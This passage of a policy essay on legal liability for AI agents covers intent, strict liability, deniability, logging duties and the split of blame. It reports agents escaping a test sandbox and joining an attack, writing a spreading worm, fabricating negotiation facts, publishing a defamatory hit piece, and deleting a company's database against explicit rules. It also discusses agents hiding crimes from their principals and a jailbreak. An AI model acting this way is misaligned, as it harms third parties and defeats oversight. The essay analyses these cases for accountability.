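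Gervais and Nay keep intent but treat it as a legal tool for assigning responsibility rather than a fact about somebody's mind. Courts convict companies, which have no minds, by attributing to them what their employees knew and wanted. Similarly, a court would treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, such as a damages claim. The system would not become a legal person, and its human principal would be held responsible. The court would consider how much initiative the system took, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its makers had encouraged people to rely on it, how opaque it was and how dangerous the setting was.

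Two experiments support the idea that agents behave purposefully. In the first, an agent had to build a working web server while researchers sabotaged the work with missing components, blocked permissions and corrupted files. In 50 trials the agent never switched to a different goal. It succeeded more often when it faced all the obstacles at once than when it faced only a few, apparently because it dropped its first approach and invented another. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licences. They regularly made up budget limits and costs, although nobody had told them to deceive.

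These results are useful in court mainly as evidence that people had warning of how agents may behave. A firm that knows an agent will look for a way round every obstacle should expect it to try to get round safeguards too. OpenAI's agents behaved much like this when they met test problems they could not solve.

The experiments do not show that an agent intends harm, however. The server-building agent was persistent about building a server, and the coding agent about getting the software running on forty machines. The coding agent may never have represented infecting strangers' computers as a goal. A court that inferred intent from persistence could treat nearly every accident by a capable agent as deliberate. The five factors also have no fixed weights, so two judges could reach opposite results on the same facts. Attribution would probably raise f, but a firm would find it hard to estimate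 by how much, and it needs that estimate to decide how much to spend on safety.

### Using the agent's design as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang propose a smaller change. Their "Operational Agency" is a way of organising evidence after an accident so that a court can work back from the machine to the people who shaped it. The court would treat how the system pursued goals as a stand-in for intent, how it predicted the results of its actions as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety features as evidence of the standard of care its makers had applied. The court would then draw a graph of every human, firm and AI system involved and use it to divide the blame.

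In one example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot starts a group of ScraperBots that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction and the developer supplied a general-purpose tool, so each can say the copying was not their doing. Under Operational Agency, the court would look at whether the developer had let CreatorBot start other agents without limits and whether anything in its design checked what they copied.

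The third stand-in is the most persuasive, because people choose a system's safety features. The first two are weaker. Anthropic's model wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be an attack, which is evidence of the model's foresight. But no employee had read the remark at the time, so it proves little about what Anthropic's staff foresaw. It does suggest that a monitor reading the model's reasoning could have raised an alarm. That is an argument about whether Anthropic took enough care, and it would fit into an ordinary negligence case.

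Mukherjee and Chang intend the method to work for defendants as well as against them. That could improve incentives even if it left the average f unchanged. Under negligence, a firm gains from taking a precaution only if courts can tell that it did. Better evidence would raise f for a start-up that skipped the approval step and lower it for one that did not, and that difference would give start-ups a reason to include the step.

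### Strict liability and the tiger's cage

After the breaches, Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared AI developers to the owner of a tiger. Nelson told the Los Angeles Times that an owner who leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does, even if the owner meant no harm. That is an argument from negligence, because it depends on the owner's failure to lock the cage. The law on wild animals is stricter, and the owner is liable even if the cage was securely locked.

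Weil wants the stricter rule to apply to developing the most advanced AI. American courts already apply it to blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals, reasoning that these stay dangerous however careful people are. OpenAI had written rules against such conduct, trained its models to follow them and isolated the test environment, but the agents still got out. Weil takes this as a sign that reasonable care cannot remove the danger.

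OpenAI's later disclosures about its unused monitors and the alert in June weaken that example. If ordinary care would have stopped the agents, negligence law can deal with the breach, and the breach shows little about the danger that remains when everyone is careful. But the public knows about the monitors only because OpenAI published a long report. The better argument for strict liability may be that victims should not have to depend on such a report to prove their case.

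Gervais and Nay distinguish software from tigers because nobody engineers a tiger. A developer chooses what an agent is trained to do, so a court can at least examine those choices. A negligence claim is therefore more feasible against a developer than against a zookeeper, though still not easy. A more serious difficulty is deciding which agents and developers a liability rule should cover, because explosions are always dangerous but most agents do routine work such as fixing spreadsheets. A rule for "frontier" developers would cover the company that trained the coding agent's model but might miss the start-up that gave the agent unattended access to a public registry.

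Herbosch thinks that AI is similar enough to ordinary products that existing law needs only modest changes, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which a maker is strictly liable. This change would help a victim only if they could show that the data caused the harm, which would be difficult if the harm came from a worm that an agent wrote to get round a missing file.

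Strict liability would bring f close to 1, since the victim would have to prove little more than that the firm's agent caused the harm. Whether it would make a firm safer than negligence does depends on how often negligence claims succeed. Suppose victims can identify the coding firm in 90 per cent of cases and always reach a court. If f is 0.95 under strict liability, q is 0.855 and the approval step saves the firm $427,500 a year, so the firm takes the step, which costs $400,000. The firm also takes it under negligence, even if f is only 0.5 and q is 0.45, because doing so removes its liability altogether and saves it $450,000.

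That result still depends on f and on a careless firm paying for the whole accident. If f under negligence is only 0.3, the saving falls to $270,000 and the firm skips the step. The value of f could easily be that low when victims must prove what reasonable care means for a new kind of agent, using records the defendant holds.

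## How delegating to an agent lets people deny responsibility

The rules on fault are lenient when nobody intended an agent to cause harm. Anyone who wants to cause harm therefore has a reason to make it look like an accident, and an AI agent can make that fairly easy. Deniability is a principal's ability to say credibly that it did not order, foresee or control what its agent did.

Suppose the freelancer in the coding example secretly wants a package to spread, because a competitor of one of the likely victims is paying for it. The freelancer has tried the agent at home and noticed that it often writes self-copying software when a package is missing and it has many passwords. The freelancer therefore gives it all the client's passwords, asks it to get the software running on all forty machines, and goes to lunch. The instruction, the package and the damage are the same as in an honest accident.

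### Four denials

The freelancer can answer the victims in several ways.

| Denial | What makes it believable | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| "I did not order it" | The instructions contain only a lawful goal | Trial runs or messages showing that the principal expected the harmful method |
| "I did not know" | There are no logs, or nobody had the job of reading them | Alerts that somebody opened, reports from the agent, a decision to switch logging off |
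| "I could not have stopped it" | The agent finished within minutes or got round a safeguard | Needlessly broad permissions, an unused stop button, days in which the agent kept running |
| "It was not my agent" | The account was anonymous, or anyone could have typed the name in the logs | Payment and login records, or links to other agents with a known owner |

The denials conflict with each other. People can best prove that they ordered nothing harmful by producing the agent's full instructions, but doing so admits that the agent was theirs and that records exist. An innocent firm can usually accept that. Someone who staged the accident would rather have no records, but must then ask a court to believe that the instructions were harmless without being able to read them.

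### A goal instead of an order

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine. They showed 597 people in the United States ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each spot they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

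Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and 95 per cent of them were honest. The others had to let a simple program report for them. About 75 per cent were honest when they gave the program explicit rules, such as which number to report after a 2. About 50 per cent were honest when they chose a set of example reports to train it on, and only about 15 per cent when they just had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second experiment, about 600 of the 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half of them did. The honesty of those who delegated depended on the type of instruction in almost the same way.

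The authors had predicted this, because the dial let people obtain false reports without stating a false number. But deniability may not explain the whole drop. Cheating with the dial also took less work than cheating by writing rules, and the dial's five middle settings let people cheat only a little.

Most coding agents take typed instructions, and the results for those are less alarming. When 390 people wrote instructions in plain English for a human and for a language model, about 25 per cent of the instructions called for some cheating, roughly as many as with explicit rules. There was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than humans. The gap was also small in a similar experiment on tax, where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross. People wanted a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a human to declare 85.0 per cent. But an instruction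 about how to report ten die rolls leaves less room for vagueness than an instruction to get software running on forty machines. The software instruction is more like the dial, because it sets a goal and leaves the method open.

Human and machine agents differed much more in whether they obeyed. Köbis and colleagues found that human agents carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95 per cent of such instructions in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on false reports at the end of the user's message, which a user who wanted to cheat would be unlikely to add. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but many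 others took part.

A person who refuses a dishonest instruction also remembers it and may report it. A principal who wants to be able to deny responsibility therefore has two reasons to prefer a machine, which is more likely to carry out the instruction and less likely to reveal it later.

A principal can also get harm done without giving a suspicious instruction, by choosing an agent likely to do it. In a further experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people picked an agent after seeing its past reports of die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) had found something similar with human agents. In three laboratory experiments, principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired somebody else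 to decide. Recipients got much less when hired agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Principals could keep hiring agents who shared less without ever asking them to. The scheming freelancer does the same by choosing a coding agent known for taking shortcuts.

### Who gets the blame

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) studied whether delegating a decision also shifts the blame for it, using groups of four people. One member could divide some money equally, divide it unfairly in favour of themselves and a second member, or let the second member choose between the two divisions. The other two could then punish either of them. Delegating shifted the blame to the person who made the final choice, and the prospect of escaping punishment was a strong motive for delegating.

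*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether delegating to a machine protects people from blame more than delegating to a person does. At a German university, 149 people were asked to solve ten logic puzzles. Each participant then decided whether a stranger's bonus would depend on the participant's own answers or on a delegate's. For about half of them the delegate was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the participants did. The stranger could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

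Most strangers were forgiving. In the machine group, strangers who lost the bonus still added 8.53 units on average when people had relied on their own work, and 12.96 units, about 44 cents more, when the algorithm had made the mistake. In the group with human delegates, the averages were 7.29 and 8.26, a difference small enough to be chance. Strangers therefore seemed more lenient about a bad result when people had delegated to a machine, but not when they had delegated to another person.

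This is weak evidence. The machine effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.041), and Feier and colleagues did not report a direct test of whether it was larger than the human effect. The bad result also came from an honest mistake on a puzzle rather than wrongdoing. Participants did not seem to exploit the leniency. A higher share delegated to the machine than to a human (56 against 46 per cent), but that gap could also be due to chance. Feier and colleagues cite other research in which people were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible, and a study in which sharing a decision with a machine did not significantly change how guilty people felt.

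Together, the experiments provide good evidence that vague goals encourage wrongdoing and weaker evidence that delegating to machines reduces the punishment for it. If it does, the consequences are worse than when a human delegate takes the blame, because a human who is punished has a reason to refuse next time, whereas blaming a transient agent deters nobody.

### AI henchmen

The participants in these experiments were ordinary people playing for small sums of money. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) considers what a serious criminal could do with an "AI henchman", an agent that is loyal to its user and has no respect for the law. It would obey the law when that served its user, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit, and break it whenever the benefits to the user outweighed the risks.

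In one of their stories, set in 2028, a gang tells an agent to watch an online chat about cryptocurrency, find people who have just made a lot of money, and extort them. The agent picks a 16-year-old boy whose holdings have risen to over $100,000. It works out his real name from an old email address, fabricates compromising pictures of him and threatens to send them to hundreds of people he knows. He pays $90,000, which the agent passes to the gang through a service that hides the source of cryptocurrency.

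That gang ordered the crime and depends on staying anonymous. Other principals could be identifiable but deny responsibility because they didn't know about the crime. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a henchman might hide its crimes even from its principal, as middle managers sometimes break the law to meet a target and keep the details from their superiors. The principal could then truthfully deny knowing about them. An agent has no sentence to reduce, so it can't be offered a lighter one in return for testimony, as a human accomplice might be, and the principal may be able to erase its memory.

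This is a problem for redirected deterrence. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that if principals were liable for what their agents did, a henchman would have some reason to avoid harm, especially harm that is easy to detect and trace. Liability would prevent some harm but also encourage the agent to conceal the rest. In another of their stories, military agents carry out an assassination and imitate the coding style of well-known foreign hackers. Investigators who identified agents by their habits, as in the RubyGems case, would accuse the wrong people.

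How easily people can deny responsibility depends on how loyal and careful their agents are. A careless agent can leave traces that implicate the person who delegated to it. Köbis and colleagues also note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A boss can hint at a crime in conversation, but an agent usually needs written instructions, and the company that runs the model may have kept a copy.

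### An agent with an anonymous operator

In February 2026 an AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. An account called crabby-rathbun had proposed a small change that might make matplotlib faster. According to Willison, the proposal was clearly AI-generated, and after Shambaugh rejected it, the account replied with a link to the post, which accused him of prejudice.

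In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh describes an 1,100-word attack that included invented facts. The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later and called the project a "social experiment". The agent, MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents, and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did.

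The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They said they had supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but probably meant "did not". They did not claim that they had been unable to stop the agent, and such a claim would have been hard to defend because they left it running for six days after the attack.

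Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The best evidence for autonomy was the agent's activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Shamblog reports that it worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. But the operator could have messaged it at any time during those hours, and nobody outside had logs of their conversations.

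A file describing the agent's personality does not settle the matter. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to "stand down", but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. The only supposedly full copy came from the operator and might be incomplete or invented. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator then deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, so it may no longer be possible to check.

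Even the explanation Shambaugh considered least likely was plausible. A person could write a libel and blame it on an agent that never existed. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged" agent and notes that humans were clearly behind a good deal of the supposed AI behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

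If a court shared Shambaugh's estimates, it could not find that the operator intended the attack, but it might still find the operator careless. Shambaugh thinks the attack may have been a predictable result of the personality file and the operator's indifference. In most American states, a private person who sues for defamation needs to prove only negligence. Anonymity protected the operator best. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's identity but did not publish them because he did not want a witch hunt.

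### Telling a staged accident from a real one

Outsiders can struggle to tell sabotage from malfunction, however carefully they look. Suppose that one in twenty runaway packages is deliberate, and that deliberate and accidental ones leave the same traces on victims' machines. An investigator who has only those traces should put the chance of intent at 5 per cent in every case. To show that intent is more likely than not, as a civil court would require, a victim needs evidence more than 19 times as likely to exist if the release was deliberate than if it was accidental. A vague instruction falls far short of that, because innocent users often write them too. A record of the freelancer rehearsing the release at home might be enough.

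Staging matters most when the principal has little money. The freelancer with $20,000 in savings could pay for only a tiny part of the damage, so prison is the main threat, and successful staging removes it. Strict liability would give a rich firm less to gain from pretending, because the firm would pay the same compensation for sabotage as for an accident, but it would do very little to deter the freelancer.

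Investigators can also look at who was hurt. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, ran into a problem with its credentials in April. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume in about nine seconds, destroying the company's main database and backups stored nearby. Since PocketOS was the victim, it is hard to see why anyone there would have staged this. If a firm's agents only ever malfunctioned in ways that hurt its competitors, an investigator should be suspicious, although a single incident would prove little.

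PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent broke them. Nobody could have intervened within nine seconds. But Brinsa points out that the agent's token let it delete live data, and that the cloud platform did not ask for confirmation. A principal who claims that an agent was unstoppable therefore has to explain its permissions as well as its instructions. Evidence about permissions is fairly easy to use, because computer systems usually record who granted access to what. Excessive permissions are good evidence of carelessness but much weaker evidence of intent, since careless people also grant too much access.

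### California's ban on blaming the AI

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which began as the bill AB 316, bars one form of denial. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The law firm Baker Botts, which calls the provision narrow but targeted, says it took effect on 1 January 2026.

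Assemblywoman Maggy Krell wrote the bill with a different danger in mind, and her *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) refers to chatbots that had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. But the definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers systems with any level of autonomy that can influence "physical or virtual environments", which plainly includes a coding agent.

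California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) was more sweeping when Krell introduced it that January, because it contained the ban but nothing to protect other defences. The final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. According to the Legislature's analysis, the state Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available.

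In the coding example, the start-up could no longer deny responsibility by saying that the agent had published the package on its own initiative. It could still argue that no reasonable firm would have expected an agent to invent a missing package, or that the freelancer had handed over too many passwords. The first argument is close to the one that California has banned, so courts will have to decide when evidence that a firm could not foresee its agent's behaviour amounts to a claim that the agent acted autonomously.

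The ban probably matters most for causation. A defendant can sometimes escape liability by showing that someone else's independent and unforeseeable act came between its own carelessness and the harm. The new section seems to prevent a firm from using its agent's act as this kind of defense. This would raise f, the chance that a court finds an identified firm liable, but perhaps only slightly, because the victim must still prove negligence or another ground for liability.

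In California, "I did not order it" is now a weaker answer to a claim for damages, because the agent's initiative no longer excuses the principal. A defendant can still say "I did not know" to argue that the harm was not foreseeable, or "I could not have stopped it" to argue that no reasonable precaution would have prevented it. California's ban on the autonomy excuse does not affect the denial "it was not my agent", because a victim must first show that the defendant developed, modified or used the AI. The ban also does not help prosecutors. Bot Mutiny describes a suit against OpenAI that is an early attempt to use the ban.

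### Deliberate ignorance

A principal that avoids finding out what its agents do may get less protection than it hopes, because American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court considered a manufacturer that had copied a French company's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The court held that for ignorance to count as knowledge, a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so recklessness and negligence are not enough.

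Suppose the start-up's engineers warn a manager that its agents are probably publishing harmful packages, and the manager responds by switching off the publication logs. A court could well find that the manager knew about the packages. If the start-up had never installed logs, the manager would have taken no step to avoid finding out and might not have suspected anything.

The requirement of high probability is hard to apply to AI agents, because a firm can expect that one of its many runs will eventually end in a break-in without believing that any particular run is likely to end in one. The doctrine fits better once an agent has started to misbehave. Staff who see an alert and decide not to open it are in a much worse legal position than staff who never received one.

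Deliberate ignorance also can't substitute for intent, only for knowledge. Under the federal hacking statute, prosecutors might use the doctrine to help prove that an engineer knew an agent had no permission to enter a computer, but not that the engineer intended the agent to enter. The scheming freelancer did intend the entry, and evidence of the trials at home would prove that directly, so prosecutors would not need the doctrine.

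Developers that supply agents to other people may find it easier to plead ignorance. Brinsa recounts that Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the Federal Trade Commission, dissented in 2024 from the commission's case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate consumer reviews. Ferguson argued that a company whose product has lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will break the law with it. The commission set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. "Reason to know" covers more than the Supreme Court's test because the company need not have actually believed anything. But a developer with millions of customers will seldom have reason to suspect the one who wants an agent to break the law.

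### Duties to keep records

The deliberate-ignorance doctrine hardly applies to a firm that never collected the evidence, but a duty to keep logs would. If the start-up had to record its agents' instructions, permissions and actions, not having those records would itself be a breach, and a victim would not have to show why they were missing.

American law does not generally go that far. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party must preserve electronic records once it expects a lawsuit. If it loses them, a judge may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable, but only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. A firm that wiped its servers after hearing from a victim's lawyer would be in serious trouble, but one whose system had always deleted every session automatically probably would not, particularly if it could point to its customers' privacy. O'Keefe and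 colleagues note, for instance, that OpenAI deletes ChatGPT's temporary chats after thirty days.

The EU's AI Act will require the makers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. "High-risk" refers mainly to uses such as hiring, credit and border control, so the requirement usually wouldn't cover an ordinary coding agent.

A wider duty would have to carry a substantial penalty. Deleting logs could save the coding firm in the earlier example $500,000 a year, so it would keep them only if it expected to lose more than that by deleting them. Deterring deletion may be easier than deterring the release itself, because an inspector can check for logs without waiting for an accident.

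The contents of the logs matter as much as their existence. The instructions show what the principal asked for, though the scheming freelancer's would look innocent. A record of who opened an alert, and when, can disprove a claim of ignorance. Permission settings and the times when someone could have halted the agent help show whether the principal could have stopped it. Records of trial runs would be the most useful evidence that an accident was staged, but a logging duty that applied only to agents in commercial service would not cover trial runs at home.

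Logs are also more reliable if somebody other than the principal holds them, because the agent or the principal might otherwise alter them. A company that provides the model can keep its own copy of the instructions, although the matplotlib case shows how a user can spread the work over several providers so that none has a complete record. All such duties depend on knowing whose logs to demand. Even if MJ Rathbun's operator had kept perfect records, nobody could have ordered the operator to hand them over without a name.

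## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users

Even good records that show a user, a start-up and a developer all contributed to a release do not settle which of them should pay. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that the Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new safety rules, although few precedents establish who owes damages when an agent causes harm. Blame is harder to divide because the developer's training and the user's instructions both shape what an agent does.

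### The cheapest preventer

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply.

Suppose twenty start-ups run coding agents on the same developer's model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of causing $1 billion of damage. If every start-up adopts the $400,000 approval step, the risk halves at a total cost of $8 million a year. If the developer could halve the risk by retraining the model for $2 million a year, the developer would be the cheapest preventer. An approval step would then prevent only $250,000 of expected harm a year at each start-up, so it would no longer be worth its $400,000 cost.

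The answer changes if only three of the start-ups let their agents publish packages. Three approval steps cost $1.2 million and prevent $1.5 million of expected harm, while retraining still costs $2 million. The start-ups can now prevent the harm most cheaply, and retraining for this purpose would waste money. As a rough guide, the developer is the better target for a fault that appears wherever people use the model, and the deployer for a danger that comes from one unusual use.

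Courts seldom have figures like these. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested an easier test, under which liability falls on whoever was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result. The owners of infected computers were not, since they had never heard of the agent. But the test doesn't cover whether anyone can find the party it identifies or collect money from them, and both are doubtful in some versions of the coding example.

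### Four versions of the runaway package

Suppose the freelancer asks the agent to write and release a worm. The freelancer is best placed to prevent the harm, because society loses nothing if the request is never made. Criminal law already covers this case, since the freelancer intends the break-ins, as Robert Morris did. The developer could train its model to refuse, but security researchers ask for similar code for lawful reasons, and a model strict enough to stop every criminal would also refuse many researchers.

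However, the threat of damages hardly deters a freelancer who has only $20,000. In a statement to senators, the Institute for Law & AI warned that existing law will not do enough to deter malicious misuse of AI. This is a reason to require developers to block the most blatant requests, which costs little, even if the law still mainly targets the user.

Suppose the freelancer makes an innocent request, but the start-up has given its agent an account on the public registry and nobody reviews what the agent publishes. The start-up chose those permissions and can change them in an afternoon. The developer may not know that the account exists, and the freelancer can't see whether anyone at the start-up is checking. Even if the start-up paid for a model advertised as able to work alone, it is just as good a target for liability, because it could have added an approval step that was worth the expense.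 The advertising could, however, justify letting the start-up recover some of its losses from the developer.

In another version, the start-up does review packages, but the model hides the copying routine inside an ordinary-looking installer and the reviewer misses it. Nobody asked the model to do this. The tendency came from its training, so it would presumably appear at other start-ups too. A start-up can test a commercial model before using it but usually cannot see or alter its weights, and a freelancer can do even less. The developer can retrain the model, restrict what it sells, or charge more for dangerous uses. Even if the developer could not have predicted this trick, it is much better placed than its customers to learn from the accident.

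Finally, suppose a stranger downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and uses it to release a worm. The stranger is again the person who could most easily have prevented the harm, but may be impossible to find. The developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer, so its main precaution is not to publish the weights, which also prevents people from using them lawfully.

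Suppose lawful users gain $50 million a year from a model, and publishing it adds a 1 in 100 annual chance of a worm that does $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so publication is worthwhile. But a developer that gives the model away earns little of the $50 million, and it might not publish if it had to pay for the harm. If the chance were 1 in 10, the expected harm would be $100 million a year and the developer should not publish. It would also be the only party that could prevent the harm and that a court could find. These figures depend on what other models are available, because withholding one prevents very little harm if criminals can download another that is just as good.

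Nobody has reliable figures for either side of that comparison. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, describes a letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models. They argued that such models strengthen defences and make AI more transparent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks open models are more likely to have the opposite effect. According to the same report, Mindgard, a British security company, used a jailbreak (usually a set of cleverly worded requests) to get Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Jailbreaks also work on models available only through a company's website, so the result doesn't show how much danger comes from publishing the weights.

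### The case for sparing developers

Developers can object that they have broken no law when a customer misuses their product, and that it is unfair to make them pay for a criminal's choice. They also argue that liability would slow useful work. An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional notes that American law limited liability for Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone masts and social media, and warns that lawsuits could halt the software industry's growth. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, several Republicans worried about falling behind China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

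The list of exemptions is weak evidence, because governments tend to protect technologies they already consider valuable. The medical implant case is stronger evidence, because suppliers left that market when they feared liability for other companies' products.

A reader's reply beneath the essay focuses on injuries to people who have no contract with the developer. When a careless developer injures such a person, one of them has to bear the loss, and leaving it with the victim is also a policy choice. Only the developer could have spent more on safety. This is a strong argument for making negligent developers pay, but a much weaker one for making a careful developer pay for a worm that a customer deliberately ordered.

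The fairness objection is also weaker when the model misbehaves unprompted, because customers have not misused it and cannot see or change the tendency that caused the harm. Making them pay would seem at least as unfair as making the developer pay, and would do less to prevent future accidents.

A bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis would, according to PYMNTS, make developers immune from liability when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, but only if the developers publish a model card (a summary of how the model works and performs) and key design specifications. Disclosure helps a doctor decide when to distrust a diagnostic tool. It would help the freelancer less, because developers can disclose only the tendencies they know about.

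### When each party expects another to pay

A penalty that several parties share may fail to move any of them. If a firm expects to pay only a fraction s of the damages, it buys a precaution if

C < s × q × Δp × D

If q is 1, the approval step saves the start-up $500,000 a year when it expects to pay the whole bill. If it expects to split the bill equally with the developer and the freelancer, the saving falls to about $167,000, so the start-up skips the step, which costs $400,000. It would need to expect to pay at least 80 per cent of the bill for the step to be worth buying. The developer may be making the same calculation about retraining, so the parties can skip a precaution that would benefit society even though all of them are liable.

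Many legal systems use joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible parties, even if the others have no money. If the party that pays can recover contributions from the others, each can still expect to bear only its own share. But if the others can't pay their shares, the richest party bears nearly the whole sum, so it has a good reason to be careful while the others have almost none.

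A negligence rule can avoid this problem. If the developer and the freelancer have both taken reasonable care, a careless start-up faces the whole $1 million of expected damages and can escape liability by adopting the approval step. But if the other two are also careless and a court splits the damages equally, the start-up expects to pay only about $333,000, which is less than the step costs. Each party therefore has a weaker financial incentive to take care when the others are careless.

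A legislature could instead make each party pay the full damages, with no sharing. This would not weaken anyone's incentive to take precautions, but the developer and the start-up might both buy precautions when only one was worth the money, or might stop doing business with each other. Prison sentences already work this way, since a court that convicts two executives of the same offence does not split one sentence between them.

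### Contracts that move the loss

Parties often agree by contract who will pay for harm. Dickinson Wright reported in November 2026 that one of the biggest AI providers had updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term binds a start-up that accepts it, but a stranger whose computer is infected can still sue the developer.

A developer can protect itself better with an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another's losses. Suppose the start-up owns $5 million and has promised to indemnify the developer. If a court orders the developer to pay $2 million for a small accident, the start-up pays and the developer loses nothing. If the damages are $1 billion, the developer still loses $995 million. The promise therefore hardly affects the developer's reason to prevent a disaster, but can remove its reason to prevent small accidents.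 That is unfortunate because a developer might learn from small accidents that its model has a dangerous tendency before the tendency causes a disaster.

Contracts can also limit what a start-up recovers from a developer. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability to a customer at the fees paid over the previous year. If a worm did $1 billion of damage, the law might make the start-up pay the victims. Under such a cap, a start-up that had paid $300,000 for the model that year could recover no more than that, even if the fault lay entirely in the model, so the developer would have very little to lose.

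Contracts sometimes improve safety. A developer that had to bear part of the risk could charge a start-up less if it had an approval step. Hyperdimensional proposes letting AI systems negotiate the terms for each commercial use, so that a florist would get more generous protection than a hospital. Cloud computing companies already indemnify customers for low-risk uses. But AI companies that took part in the scheme would be immune from ordinary injury claims, and people outside the contract would depend on whatever compensation the two companies had agreed. The essay accepts that the scheme would probably not be enough for catastrophic risks.

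Some proposals would restrict these terms. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, would void business contracts that shift a leading developer's liability onto others. This would protect start-ups with no bargaining power, but it could also stop a large bank from accepting a risk it understands better than the developer does.

### Who would pay under the new rules

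No federal statute deals specifically with liability for AI agents, as Dickinson Wright noted in November 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The table shows who would be liable in each version of the coding example under the main proposals and a new European law.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | User ordered the worm | Start-up allowed unreviewed publishing | Model acted unprompted, despite review | Stranger removed the safeguards |
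|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley–Murphy) | Announced on 1 October 2026, not law | User, and developer if its safeguards were inadequate | Perhaps the start-up, and developer if its safeguards were inadequate | Developer, if its safeguards were inadequate | Stranger, perhaps developer |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025, not law | User, perhaps developer | Developer if the model was defective, perhaps the start-up | Developer, if the model was defective | Stranger, and perhaps developer if it should have expected the change |
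| Rhode Island and New York bills | Introduced; still bills in July 2026 | User | Start-up | Developer | Stranger |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Discussion draft of 7 October 2026 | Unclear | Probably developer | Developer | Unclear |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Adopted in 2024; covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Start-up or developer, if the product was defective | Start-up, perhaps developer | Start-up and developer, if the model was defective | Usually nobody |

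#### The Hawley–Murphy bill

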